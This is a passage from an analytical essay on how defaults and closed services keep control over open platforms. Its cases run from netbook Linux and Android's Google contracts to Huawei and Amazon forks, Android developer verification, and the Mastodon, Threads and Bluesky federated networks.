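In October 2007 the Taiwanese company Asus began selling the Eee PC, a seven-inch laptop that cost 400 dollars or less. It came with Linux, partly because Windows Vista, Microsoft's operating system at the time, could not fit into the laptop's four gigabytes of storage. Acer and others followed with similar machines, called netbooks. For the first time a popular type of PC had Linux as its default.

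Microsoft had planned to stop supplying the older Windows XP to most PC makers in June 2008, but that April it announced that it would keep selling XP for small, cheap laptops, known as netbooks. IDG News Service, which obtained the terms, reported a price of 26 dollars a copy in developing countries and 32 dollars elsewhere, with discounts of up to 10 dollars for manufacturers that kept within limits that included a 10.2-inch screen and an 80-gigabyte disk. The limits stopped manufacturers from putting cheap XP on their better laptops. The *Wall Street Journal* estimated in April 2009 that, after marketing rebates, Microsoft received less than 15 dollars for each netbook, compared with 50 to 60 dollars for a PC with Vista.

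Windows' share of US netbook sales rose from less than 10 per cent in the first half of 2008 to 96 per cent in February 2009, according to figures from the retail tracker NPD that Microsoft published that April. They cover only American retailers, and other figures suggest that Linux lost share more slowly elsewhere. Dell, which sold many machines directly, said that about a third of its Mini 9 netbooks went out with Ubuntu. ABI Research estimated that Linux was on 32 per cent of the netbooks shipped worldwide in 2009, though other analysts thought its share was much lower.

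Linux still cost manufacturers less than XP, so price can't be the whole explanation. The manufacturer MSI said customers returned its Linux netbooks at least four times as often as its Windows ones because they did not want to learn an unfamiliar system. Dell reported similar return rates for both. It had put more work into its version of Ubuntu than some competitors had put into theirs, so careless preparation may have caused some of the returns.

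Baumol's theory fits the price cut well. Microsoft sold Windows for much less where a rival could enter, and used the hardware limits to keep its price up everywhere else. Buyers of cheap laptops benefited from Linux even if they never used it, but Microsoft regained control of the first screen within about a year.

### Preinstalled Linux, with and without the programs

Valve has put preinstalled Linux on sale twice, which helps separate the effect of the default from the effect of missing programs. In 2012 its co-founder Gabe Newell called Windows 8 a "catastrophe" for the PC business and described Linux as a hedge, because Microsoft was adding its own app store to Windows. In November 2015 Alienware and other PC makers began selling Steam Machines, living-room computers with Valve's Linux-based SteamOS. Most Windows games did not run on them and few people bought one. Linux's average share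 of Steam computers fell from 0.95 per cent in 2015 to 0.62 per cent in 2017, according to GaugeDB.

In August 2018 Valve released Proton, software that translates a Windows game's requests to the operating system into their Linux equivalents, so the developer does not have to produce a Linux version. Linux's share recovered only slightly, from 0.56 per cent in 2018 to 0.97 per cent in 2021. In February 2022 Valve released the Steam Deck, a handheld computer with SteamOS and Proton preinstalled. The share doubled to 1.95 per cent by 2024, when SteamOS accounted for about 41 per cent of the Linux machines in the survey. Preinstalling Linux seems to have worked once it could run Windows games.

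Growth since then has come mainly from distributions that most people have to install themselves, such as CachyOS. Linux averaged 3.82 per cent over the twelve surveys to November 2026, up 1.29 percentage points on the previous twelve, and SteamOS contributed only 0.11 points of that increase. The Deck may also have helped indirectly, because it gave game studios a reason to make sure their games worked with Proton. Windows still runs on 93.57 per cent of Steam's computers. Deck owners see Valve's own store first, although they may install other software or even Windows.

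In May 2003 Munich's city council set its own default by voting to move about 14,000 PCs to Linux, although Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, had interrupted a skiing holiday to talk to the mayor. The city built a distribution called LiMux and had installed it on almost 15,000 PCs by 2013. It calculated that it had saved more than 10 million euros compared with using Windows, but a study Microsoft commissioned from Hewlett-Packard contradicted this. Staff complained about exchanging documents with people who used Office, and some departments kept Windows for specialist programs.

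In 2017 Munich's council decided to return to Windows, at a cost of about 50 million euros for the new PCs alone. Politics played a part. Dieter Reiter, who became mayor in 2014, had criticised LiMux since taking office, and Microsoft had moved its German headquarters into the city in 2016, though Reiter denied any connection. The consultancy Accenture had traced many of the problems to the fragmented way the city ran its computers, which a different operating system would not have fixed. Nobody had forced Windows on the city's staff through a preinstalled default, so the return counts against an explanation based on distribution alone.

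France's gendarmerie had a better experience. It first switched to programs that also ran on Windows, adopting OpenOffice in 2005 and then Firefox. In 2008 it began replacing Windows itself with Ubuntu, which it installed on tens of thousands of PCs and still uses.

Chromebooks avoid the shortage of programs by running most of them as web pages. These laptops, on sale since 2011, run Google's ChromeOS, which uses the Linux kernel. ChromeOS had nearly 11 per cent of the desktop market in 2020, ahead of Apple's macOS at 7.5 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by Statista. IDC counted new machines, and schools were buying many laptops because of the pandemic. Measured by page views, ChromeOS had only 2.06 per cent of desktop use in North America in July 2026, according to StatCounter data examined by Windows Latest. A school that buys Chromebooks does not need Microsoft's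 Windows, but it depends on Google for updates, accounts and management tools.

The end of support for Windows 10 in October 2025 gave millions of people a reason to leave Windows. Many of their PCs did not meet the hardware requirements for Windows 11 but could have run Linux for free. Most stayed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 continues gaining traction, nears 75% market share*, Windows 11 rose from just over half of Windows PCs in late 2025 to 72.78 per cent about five months after support ended. Almost a year after the deadline, Valve (2026) still found Windows 10 on 23.61 per cent of Steam's computers and Linux on 3.05 per cent. That survey included unusually many Chinese players, which tends to lower the Linux figure, but by far too little to explain the gap.

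### Who earned from free server software

Sun never recovered from the shift to cheap servers, and Oracle bought it in 2010. Red Hat did well by selling support for its distribution, with revenue of about 3.4 billion dollars in its last full year before IBM acquired it in 2019. The cloud companies earned far more. Azure and related services brought Microsoft more than 75 billion dollars in fiscal 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Much of that revenue has nothing to do with Linux, and analysts at Stifel attributed about half of Azure's growth in fiscal 2026 to OpenAI, as TNW (2026) reported. But most of the processor cores that Azure's customers rent now run Linux, which Ballmer called a cancer in 2001.

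Cloud companies earned from other people's open software in the same way. Shay Banon published Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of text and records, in 2010 under a licence that allowed almost any use, and co-founded Elastic to sell services around it. In October 2015 Amazon began offering Elasticsearch on its own cloud, which required no permission and no royalty to Elastic. Amazon already had the data centres and the customers, who could add a search service to their existing bill. Elastic also sold a hosted version and ran part of it on Amazon's computers, so Amazon earned something from that version too.

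In January 2021 Elastic changed the licence for new versions, offering users a choice of two. One required anyone selling the program as a service to publish the code of all the other software they used to provide it, and the other prohibited such services. A week later Amazon announced that it would fork the last version under the old licence, and the fork became OpenSearch. Elastic's revenue still grew from 608 million dollars in fiscal 2021 to nearly 1.5 billion in fiscal 2025.

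The same thing happened faster with Redis, a database that keeps data in memory for fast access. The company behind it restricted the licence on 20 March 2024. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey, backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle. Amazon then priced its ordinary Valkey service 20 per cent below the equivalent Redis one. Elastic again offered an open-source licence in 2024, and Redis did so in 2025, but both forks continued.

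A company that tightens its licence can protect only later versions, and a cloud firm with enough engineers can continue from the last free one. Such forks keep prices down and protect users from the original developer. But when anyone may host a program, as with most open-weight models, the developer has to compete with firms that already have the customers. Those firms do pay for some of the upkeep. Microsoft says that for three years it has been the largest contributor among public clouds to the projects of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after much of the open software that data centres use.

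Leaving a cloud provider is easier because its rivals also run Linux, so a customer can often move a program with few changes. Databases, access rules and monitoring tools that work with only one provider are harder to replace. Providers also used to charge customers for moving their data out, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft dropped those fees for departing customers in early 2024, after the European Union had passed a law to phase them out. TNW reported that in June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Azure and Amazon's cloud should both count as gatekeepers, which would bring limits on customer lock-in.

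## Android's open code and closed services

Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, runs on the Linux kernel. In 2005 Google bought the company developing it, expecting people to start searching the web on phones, and the first Android phone went on sale in 2008. About 80 per cent of smart mobile devices, both in Europe and worldwide, ran Android in July 2018, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018). The European Commission (2026) put the share of EU users with an Android device at 60 per cent.

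Google publishes the code of new Android versions. Anyone may copy it, change it and sell phones that run it, all without paying, and a phone maker can keep its changes secret, except those to the kernel. But Google keeps the Play Store, Gmail, Maps and YouTube closed, along with Play Services, a background program that does jobs for other apps. Phone makers need a contract to install any of these closed programs.

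Suppose a programmer writes a taxi app for ordinary Android phones. The app gets the customer's position from Play Services, shows it on a Google map and uses Google to deliver the message that the taxi has arrived. On a phone with only Android's open code, the app may install and open, but the map stays blank and the message never comes. The app uses these services through application programming interfaces (APIs), which define the requests one program can send to another. The programmer could rewrite the app for another company's APIs, but that would be worthwhile only if it brought in enough extra customers.

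| What an app needs | In the open code | In Google's closed services |
|---|---|---|
| The phone's position | Basic readings from GPS and the network | A quicker estimate that combines several signals |
| Messages while the app is closed | No shared delivery service | Google's delivery service |
| A map inside the app | None | Google Maps |
| Payment inside the app | None | Google Play's billing system |

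### What phone makers had to sign

The Commission's 2018 decision concerned three types of contract. Under one of them, the distribution agreement, a maker that wanted the Play Store also had to install Google Search and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser. Makers told the Commission they needed the Play Store because customers expected to find it on a new phone and could not lawfully download it themselves. A company with its own version of Android therefore could not offer the store without these apps.

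Before signing, a maker also had to accept an anti-fragmentation agreement, which barred it from selling even one device with a version of Android that Google had not approved. This was the most direct obstacle to a fork. A maker with fifty approved models would have risked losing the Play Store on all of them by selling one more with a fork. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026), the Commission accepted that Google could set technical standards for phones with Google's apps, but objected to Google imposing them on phones without those apps.

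The agreement affected Alibaba in September 2012, when Acer was about to launch a phone with Alibaba's operating system, Aliyun, but cancelled the launch. Alibaba said Google had threatened to end its cooperation with Acer over Android. Google replied that Aliyun was an incompatible version of Android and that Acer had promised not to sell incompatible versions.

Under the third contract, Google shared its advertising revenue with makers and mobile networks that installed no rival search app on an agreed range of devices. Suppose a maker sells ten million phones and receives two dollars from Google for each. A rival search engine that wants a place on one million of them has to make up for the maker's loss of the whole 20 million dollars, which is 20 dollars for each of those phones. If Google's payment for each phone depended only on that phone, the rival would only have to beat two dollars.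 The contract would also have hurt forks indirectly, since a deal with a search engine was an obvious way to fund one.

The revenue-sharing part of the case was the weakest, and the EU's General Court annulled it in 2022. The Commission had exaggerated how much of the market the deals covered and had made four errors in calculating whether an equally efficient rival could match them. Google had by then moved to deals for individual devices, which the Commission had not treated as illegal. But the two kinds of deal together covered more than half of the Google Android devices sold in the European Economic Area between 2011 and 2016, and the judges considered this when they assessed the other contracts.

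The Commission fined Google 4.34 billion euros, and the General Court reduced this to 4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026, almost eight years after the Commission's decision. Google had argued that the Commission needed to compare actual events with what would have happened without the contracts, and that only the exclusion of equally efficient competitors should count. The judges rejected both arguments, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Google Android* (2026).

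Google also argued that it needed the contracts to fund a free operating system and to keep apps working across thousands of different phones. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the Play Store alone earning billions of dollars a year. The second is more plausible, but it does not explain why the rules had to cover phones without Google's apps.

Preinstallation seems to have affected which search engine people used. In 2016 Google handled more than 95 per cent of searches on Android devices, where it came preinstalled, but less than 25 per cent on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. People who bought Windows phones may have liked Microsoft's products more than others did, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

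In October 2018 Google began letting makers that sell phones with its apps also sell forks in Europe, and started charging for the apps. None of the large makers has since released a successful fork there. According to *Appendix C* (2025) to a proposed decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, a maker pays a fee for each phone with Google's apps, and Google pays the maker for putting Search and Chrome on the home screen. For the five largest makers, which had about 75 per cent of Android smartphones in the UK in 2024, these payments at least covered the fee. All five also received a share of revenue, so they have a financial reason to stay with Google even though they are now free to leave.

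### Amazon tries without Google

Amazon already had its own shop, customers and money when it released the Fire Phone in July 2014. The phone ran Fire OS, a fork of Android that Amazon had used on its tablets since 2011. Amazon's app store had about 240,000 apps, compared with more than a million on Google Play, and owners had no easy way to use Gmail, YouTube or Google Maps, Fortune (2014) reported. Many developers had not made a separate version of their apps for Amazon's devices. Within months Amazon took a $170 million charge, mostly because of the phone, and held $83 million of unsold phones, according to Fortune (2015). It stopped making the phone in 2015.

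The phone had other problems besides missing apps. It cost as much as an iPhone, AT&T was the only US carrier that sold it, and its best-known feature made it easier to buy things from Amazon. In *Amazon exec*, Mangalindan (2014) reported that one of the company's executives blamed the price. But Amazon still could not sell enough phones after cutting the price to 99 cents with a contract that September.

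The tablets did much better with the same fork and gaps. They were cheap, and many people used them mainly for Amazon's own films and books, so having fewer apps mattered less.

Amazon also asked other companies to make devices with Fire OS. Six of the largest makers refused, saying this would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Google blamed Fire OS's failure on other causes, including the lack of the Play Store. The General Court replied that those causes were also linked to Google's commercial policy.

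In October 2026 Amazon announced new tablets with regular Android and the Play Store, which it had done without for more than a decade, according to *Amazon's new Alexa Tablets are an iPad-inspired reboot* (Sattelberg, 2026). TechSpot's *Amazon's new Alexa tablets ditch Fire OS for regular Android* (2026) reports that the change addresses the old tablets' long-standing shortage of apps. Amazon could have kept copying Android's code indefinitely, but the code alone did not give it what its customers wanted from Google.

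### Huawei at home and abroad

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, then the world's second-largest phone maker, on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed companies without a government licence. Google could no longer license its apps for new Huawei models, though phones it had already approved kept them. Huawei could still use Android's published code, because US export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download.

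The Mate 30, released that September, was Huawei's first major phone without Google's apps. Huawei promised a billion dollars to attract developers to its own store and APIs. European customers had to find another way to get Google Maps and YouTube. The change did not affect customers in mainland China, where phones already came without Google's services.

Huawei's shipments in China grew by 66 per cent year on year in the third quarter of 2019, and its share of the Chinese market reached a record 42 per cent, according to the research firm Canalys. In the second quarter of 2020, its shipments rose by 8 per cent in China and fell by 27 per cent abroad.

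The comparison exaggerates how much Google's apps mattered. Patriotic buyers helped Huawei at home, and by the second quarter of 2020 the pandemic had closed shops in much of the world while China's were reopening. Samsung's worldwide shipments fell by 30 per cent that quarter, even though its phones had all of Google's apps. From September 2020 the United States also cut Huawei off from advanced chips, and the company's sales collapsed in China too.

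Later years are more informative. Huawei found a Chinese source of advanced chips in 2023, and by IDC's count it sold more phones in China in 2025 than any other company. It has not recovered in the same way in Europe, where its phones still lack Google's apps. Scarce chips gave Huawei a reason to serve its home market first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing Google's apps, but the gap between the two markets has lasted through several generations of phones.

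In October 2024 Huawei released a version of its HarmonyOS system that contains no Android code and does not run Android apps. Huawei had to persuade Chinese developers to rewrite their apps, and the most important ones did. Android's open code had given Huawei five years to build a replacement. Without that code, the company would have needed a complete operating system in the summer of 2019.

### China without the Play Store

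Google moved its search service out of mainland China in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking, and people there cannot use the Play Store. Chinese phone makers added their own stores and services to Android's open code. Tencent, Baidu and the security company Qihoo 360 also ran large app stores, but these lost market share as Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo preinstalled their own stores on every phone they sold.

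No single company took Google's place in China. The country's five biggest phone sellers, including Apple, had market shares within about two percentage points of each other in 2025, according to IDC. Yet someone who buys a Vivo phone sees Vivo's store first, and the phone warns them when they try to install an app from elsewhere. Power spread among several companies, but each is the gatekeeper on its own phones.

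Developers did not get better terms from this competition. The phone makers' stores commonly kept 50 per cent of what a game earned, while Google's standard rate elsewhere was 30 per cent. These stores don't have to compete on price for developers, because a game that leaves one loses the owners of that brand of phone. Developers also had to submit their apps to each store and deal with several message-delivery systems. In the early years, many apps kept running in the background to receive messages, which drained batteries.

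Developers of very popular games could resist the phone makers in ways that a small studio probably could not. In 2020 miHoYo kept *Genshin Impact* out of Huawei's and Xiaomi's stores and distributed it through other channels. On 1 January 2021 Huawei removed Tencent's games in a dispute over revenue and restored them within a day. In 2024 Tencent withdrew one of its biggest games from several phone makers' stores.

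Tencent distributes software through WeChat, the messaging app that nearly everyone in China uses. Since 2017, other companies have been able to offer small programs inside WeChat, which people open without visiting an app store. This weakened the phone makers' control over distribution but put those companies under Tencent's rules. The government regulates apps on every phone, and since 2023 it has required them to be registered with the authorities before stores may carry them.

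### How functions left the open code

Before Google introduced Play Services in 2012, new functions usually reached people through new versions of Android, which phone makers and networks often took months to pass on, if they did at all. Google could update Play Services itself through the Play Store, even on phones several years old. That was good for security and for developers, who could use new functions without waiting for people to buy new phones.

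An increasing share of what Android apps relied on was no longer in the code that others could copy. Google stopped developing several of the open apps from early versions of Android, such as those for music and search, and put its effort into closed replacements. The gap between Google's own APIs and the open code kept widening from 2011 to 2018, which Google did not dispute in court. Volunteers have written a partial substitute for Play Services called microG, but they have to keep up with changes that Google can make to the original at any time.

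Google also lets an app check whether it is running on a phone that Google has certified. Banks and game companies use this check to block altered phones, which may be infected or rigged for cheating. The check can also exclude a carefully maintained fork, so someone who replaces the software on their phone may find that it works well but their bank's app won't open.

Android's open code became harder for outsiders to follow in 2025. Google had always written much of Android in private but developed some parts, such as the Bluetooth software, in public. In March 2025 it announced that it would move all the work to its internal copy, because keeping the public and internal copies in sync took too much effort. Companies with a Google licence can see the internal copy, but everyone else has to wait for the finished version. When the code for Android 16 appeared that June, it lacked the files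 that adapt Android to Google's Pixel phones. Independent developers had used those files as a model for their own versions.

From 2026 Google cut its main Android code releases from four a year to two, though it promised to keep publishing security fixes separately. The licence did not change. Most phone owners will not notice, but developers of independent versions such as LineageOS and GrapheneOS get new features later and must merge more changes at once.

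### Registering every developer

Unlike the iPhone, Android has always let people install apps from outside the official store, a practice known as sideloading. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to register with it even if they never used the Play Store. The rule applies to certified devices, which ship with Google's services. According to F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, these make up more than 95 per cent of Android devices outside China (The Hacker News, 2026).

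Enforcement of Android developer verification began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It initially covers seven app stores, including Google's, Samsung's and Xiaomi's, and reaches other countries from January 2027. Over the following months, Google will extend it to every source of apps, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. By Google's count, millions of apps are registered, and they account for more than 99 per cent of Android installations worldwide.

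Google gives security as its reason for requiring developers to register. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) reports that Google's analysis found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. Registration makes it harder for a criminal whose app Google has blocked to return under another name. Scammers also phone people and talk them through installing a harmful app.

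People can still install an unregistered app from a computer, using a tool meant for programmers. Installing one directly on the phone is deliberately slow. According to Simons (2026), *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, the owner has to find a setting in the developer menu, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. The delay should help people targeted by phone scams, because the scammer would have to keep up the deception for a day.

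The Keep Android Open campaign objects that developers have to pay Google, accept its terms, show government identification and provide evidence of their private signing key, the secret code that proves an update comes from the same developer. F-Droid has called the plan an "existential threat". Google has addressed some of these objections by letting students and hobbyists share an app with up to 50 devices without a fee or an identity document, and there is a separate guide for open-source stores. The campaign's warning that there is no opt-out is too strong, since the slow route exists.

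The critics have a stronger case about who holds the power. Until now, a developer whose app Google removed from its store could offer it elsewhere. Under the new rule, a developer whom Google refuses to register loses the normal way of getting its apps onto nearly every Android phone outside China. People who write tools for dissidents, for example, may have good reason not to give their names to a company that has to answer court orders. The 99 per cent figure offers them little reassurance, because it counts installations and so mostly reflects popular apps.

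Google's malware figure shows that apps from outside the store are riskier, but not how much of that risk registration would remove. In March 2023 Google suspended the Chinese shopping app Pinduoduo, whose developer was already well known, from the Play Store after it found malware in versions distributed elsewhere.

### Makers, developers and users

**Phone makers** did best on price. They get an operating system that would cost billions to develop, and the big ones in Britain receive more from Google than they pay it. In the 1990s, PC makers paid Microsoft for Windows and had to follow its rules about the first screen users saw. Android makers can add their own store and browser, and Google has to pay them for the best positions. Some of its British revenue-sharing deals pay more if a maker sets Chrome as the default browser, and Samsung receives money for promoting Google's assistant,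 Gemini. So makers have some say over what people see first, but they mostly sell it to Google. Any maker can leave Google and keep using Android's open code, but only Huawei has done so on a large scale, mainly in China, where its phones already had no Google apps.

Android developers can reach phones from hundreds of companies with one app, which saves them a great deal of money. They pay for this through commissions on the Play Store, which in 2018 accounted for more than 90 per cent of Android app downloads outside China. Android's openness allowed rival stores, but did not bring Google's commission down much. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had to go to court over the Play Store's terms. Developers can still leave the store, but will soon need to register with Google to do so without losing most of their customers. If they also stop using Google's APIs, they must rewrite parts of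 their apps.

A free operating system helped many companies compete at the lower end of the market, and users got cheap phones. The European Commission noted that Apple's devices typically cost more. The services most Android users see first are still ones that Google chose or paid to place there, although European regulators have added choice screens and, in July 2026, ordered Google to give rival assistants better access to Android.

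Android users can change phone makers more easily than they can leave Google. A Samsung owner who buys a Xiaomi phone can sign in to the same Google account and get most of their apps and contacts back. If they switch to an iPhone, they may have to buy apps again, and Google will still be the default search engine. Some phones also let users install an independent version of Android, but their bank's app may not work on it.

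## Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky

Social media is a harder test of openness than browsers or servers because each user's benefit depends on who else is there, which economists call a network effect. The first person to install Firefox could open almost any page on the web, but the first person to join a new social network has nobody to talk to. People who want to leave a network also have to persuade their friends to leave.

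The number of possible pairs of users gives a rough idea of how much a network's size matters. A network of n users has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling from 100 users to 200 roughly quadruples the pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900. Real networks gain less from growth than this suggests, since most people care about a few dozen contacts, but a new network still starts far behind.

Connecting two networks removes that handicap. If a network of 100 million users connects to one with a million, users of the small network gain 100 million possible contacts, while users of the large one gain only a million. The large network's owner also loses its main advantage in attracting users. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro concluded from a formal model that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit people overall.

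Mastodon and Bluesky, two alternatives to Twitter, are federated. Separately run servers exchange messages through a shared protocol, so users of one server can reach users of another. Meta's Threads is partly federated.

### How the servers connect

Mastodon is free software that the German programmer Eugen Rochko released in 2016. Anyone can run it on a server and set the rules there. Suppose Ana has an account on a server for historians and Ben has one on a server for game developers. When Ana follows Ben, her server subscribes to his posts and his server sends it a copy of each new one, so Ana doesn't need an account on Ben's server. The servers use ActivityPub, a protocol that the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body, published in 2018. Other programs, such as Pixelfed for sharing photos, use it too, and people call the connected servers the fediverse.

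An administrator can also refuse to exchange messages with another server. Many blocked the far-right network Gab after it switched to a fork of Mastodon in 2019. Gab kept running on its own, and *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) found that it had more monthly visits in spring 2024 than mastodon.social, the best-known Mastodon server.

Bluesky began in 2019 as a project inside Twitter and became a separate company in 2021. Its AT Protocol splits up the work that a Mastodon server does alone. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026) describes a personal data server that stores a user's posts, likes and follows, and a relay that gathers new records from all the data servers and passes them on. Applications then turn those records into something people can read, with a part called the app view assembling timelines and counting replies. A Mastodon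 server mostly handles posts that its own users asked for, whereas Bluesky's app view processes the whole network. That gives users complete search results and reply counts, but it makes a rival app view more work to run.

The two designs also differ in what users can take with them when they move.

| | Mastodon, to another server | Bluesky, to another data server |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Changes, because the name includes the server's address | A permanent identifier stays the same |
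| Followers | Follow the new account automatically, if the old server cooperates | Stay |
| People followed | The user exports a list and imports it | Stay |
| Posts | Remain on the old server | Move with the account |
| If the old host vanishes | Followers and posts are usually lost | The user can recover with a backup and a recovery key |

The last row matters because small servers can disappear. In February 2024, Afghanistan's Taliban government cancelled the web address queer.af, and the Mastodon server that used it went offline.

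### Leaving Twitter

Elon Musk completed the purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 and fired about half the staff a week later. Mastodon had 470,000 active users at the end of September 2022 and gained more than 2 million in the 31 days after the sale, according to Mastodon statistics cited in *Why does this chart just go down?* (Birchler, 2026). By the following summer, about 1.1 million remained. More users joined when Twitter limited how many posts people could read, but the number has fallen slowly since. In October 2026 it was about 730,000, which was 56 per cent higher than before the sale.

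Meanwhile the number of accounts grew from 3.6 million to 10.5 million. Birchler estimates that only 3 to 5 per cent of the people who signed up after the sale still use Mastodon, though some accounts are bots or duplicates. The fediverse as a whole had just over 1.3 million monthly users in October 2026, according to the tracking site FediDB (cited in Hubert 2026).

Zia, He and colleagues (2023), in *Flocking to Mastodon*, studied what happened to people's contacts when they moved from Twitter to Mastodon. They collected about 2 million tweets from 26 October to 21 November 2022 that linked to Mastodon servers or mentioned the move. They then searched the tweets and profiles for Mastodon usernames and found 136,009 people on 2,879 servers. For a tenth of these people, they also collected the accounts each one followed.

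On average, 5.99 per cent of the accounts a person followed on Twitter had also moved. The median person had 744 followers on Twitter and 38 on Mastodon, but the typical Twitter account was 11.5 years old and the typical Mastodon account 35 days old. The study also missed most newcomers, because it counted only people who had advertised their Mastodon name, and Mastodon reported more than a million registrations by 12 November. The true share of contacts who moved could therefore be several times higher, though most would probably still be on Twitter.

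Twitter made it harder for users to find their friends on other networks. In December 2022 it briefly banned links to Mastodon, and in 2023 it ended most free access to the data that friend-finding tools relied on.

### How far users gathered on a few servers

Even people who chose Mastodon to escape a single owner tended to choose the same servers. Raman, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) studied this before the Twitter sale. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* uses 67 million public posts they collected and data from a monitoring site that contacted 4,328 servers every five minutes from April 2017 to July 2018. The largest 5 per cent of servers had 90.6 per cent of the users and 94.8 per cent of the posts. The paper's introduction gives a much lower figure, 10 per cent of servers hosting almost half the users, and doesn't explain the difference.

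Raman and colleagues also found that three hosting networks carried 62 per cent of users. Amazon alone carried more than 30 per cent, on 6 per cent of the servers. Administrators each sensibly chose a cheap, familiar host, and nobody coordinated them to spread the risk. An outage at the ten most important servers could have removed 62.69 per cent of all posts.

Zia and colleagues found similar crowding after the Twitter sale, with about 96 per cent of the people they traced on the largest quarter of servers. That percentage makes Mastodon look more concentrated than it was, because a quarter of the 2,879 servers is about 720, while one company ran all of Twitter. The 2024 analysis of the fediverse also found that visits to mainstream social media were more concentrated than the fediverse's active users.

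Some people changed servers once they knew their way around Mastodon. About 4 per cent of those in the 2023 study had already done so, typically moving from a general server to one on a subject such as history or AI. On average, 47 per cent of their Twitter contacts who had joined Mastodon were at some point on the second server, compared with 11 per cent on the first. Moving was easy enough for people to join their friends on another server, although they left their old posts behind.

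It is strange to ask newcomers to choose a server, and Mastodon now suggests one. The front page of Mastodon's *Decentralized social media* has a button to join mastodon.social, followed by one to pick another server. This probably helps people who would otherwise give up, but it also gives a federated network a default server.

### Threads starts with Instagram's users

Meta launched Threads on 5 July 2023 and let people sign in with their Instagram account, keep their username and follow the same accounts with a few taps. Threads had 100 million sign-ups in five days, while Mastodon took ten years to reach 10 million.

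Most of those first users soon lost interest, just as they had on Mastodon. But Meta could keep promoting Threads posts inside Instagram and Facebook, and the audience grew again. Threads reached 500 million monthly users in June 2026 (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Threads app now has half a billion monthly users*). That October, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Threads had overtaken X, formerly Twitter, but Meta published no number to support this (Ehsan, 2026, *Meta's Threads Now Has More Monthly Users Than X*).

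Threads supports ActivityPub, but users have to turn the connection on. Since 2024, adults with public profiles have been able to let Mastodon users follow them, and since December of that year they have been able to follow people on other servers. Meta added a separate feed for outside posts in 2025. At launch, Meta promised that people would eventually be able to leave Threads and take their content to another service, but by the end of 2025 they still could not transfer their followers.

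Meta regularly announces how many people use Threads but hasn't said how many have switched on federation. Threads users have little to gain from it, because adding 1.3 million fediverse users to 500 million increases the number of people they can reach by about a quarter of one per cent. Mastodon's users could gain a great deal if enough people on Threads used the connection.

Hundreds of Mastodon administrators nevertheless pledged to block Threads before it had connected to any other server. Some distrusted Meta's moderation and handling of data. Others worried that Meta would adopt the shared protocol and later drop it, as Google had done with Google Talk.

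### Google Talk left, but Gmail stayed

Google released its chat service Talk in 2005 using XMPP, an open protocol that volunteers had developed. In January 2006 it connected Talk to other XMPP servers, so someone with an account on a university's server could chat with any Google user. In May 2013 Google began replacing Talk with Hangouts, which didn't connect to outside servers. People on independent servers could no longer chat with friends who switched unless they opened a Google account themselves.

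Google's chief executive, Larry Page, complained that Microsoft had just let its own users chat with Google's without opening its network in return. Spammers had also used outside servers to reach Google's users. Google could leave XMPP with little loss because most of its users' contacts were also on Google. The independent XMPP network was small before Google joined, and chat was moving to phones anyway, which weakens the claim critics sometimes make that Google killed XMPP. WhatsApp adapted XMPP software for its own closed network. Meta bought WhatsApp in 2014 and later clashed with European regulators over access for rival chatbots.

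Yet Google has never disconnected Gmail, which had 1.5 billion users by 2018. Email is concentrated too. Ricci's *Are We Decentralized Yet?* takes its email data from *Who's Got Your Mail?*, a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that measured who handled mail for large samples of web domains and found that a handful of companies had a dominant and growing role.

Several things have kept email federated. The internet's mail protocol dates from 1982, long before Hotmail and Gmail, and closed services such as CompuServe and AOL had to connect to it because their customers wanted to write to people elsewhere. People also use email to hear from strangers, including banks, employers and shops, so a provider that cut itself off would lose much of its usefulness. Google and Microsoft each have too many customers for the other to cut off. An organisation that owns its domain can also change provider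 and keep every address by editing the record that tells other servers where to deliver its mail, though someone with a gmail.com address can't.

The large email providers still set the terms for everyone else. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to prove where the messages came from, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints low. These rules are reasonable, and Yahoo introduced similar ones, but a small server that fails to meet them may have its mail sent to the spam folder.

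### Bluesky, layer by layer

Bluesky's designers wanted people to be able to leave even if one company attracted nearly everyone. Christine Lemmer-Webber argued in *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* (2024) that the network wasn't decentralised in any strong sense and that "credible exit" better described what it could achieve. Lemmer-Webber had worked on ActivityPub, a competing protocol, but the hosting figures support the argument.

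On 5 November 2026, Bluesky's own servers held 98.35 per cent of accounts, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky User Count & Stats*. The other 404,597 were on about 2,000 servers. The percentage is based on 24.5 million accounts, about half of Bluesky's advertised total. Counts of registered identities are higher than the advertised total, but Sifa's *atproto stats for nerds* attributes 43.5 million of those identities to mass-registration spam and similar junk.

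Ricci measures this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. Ten equal hosts would score 1,000 and a single host 10,000. Bluesky's share alone contributes about 9,670 on bskycheck's figures, although Ricci counts only active accounts.

Storage is just one layer, and outsiders have made more progress in some of the others.

| Layer | What it does | Who runs it |
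|---|---|---|
| Identity directory | Records which data server holds each account | Bluesky |
| Data server | Stores posts, likes and follows | Bluesky for about 98% of accounts |
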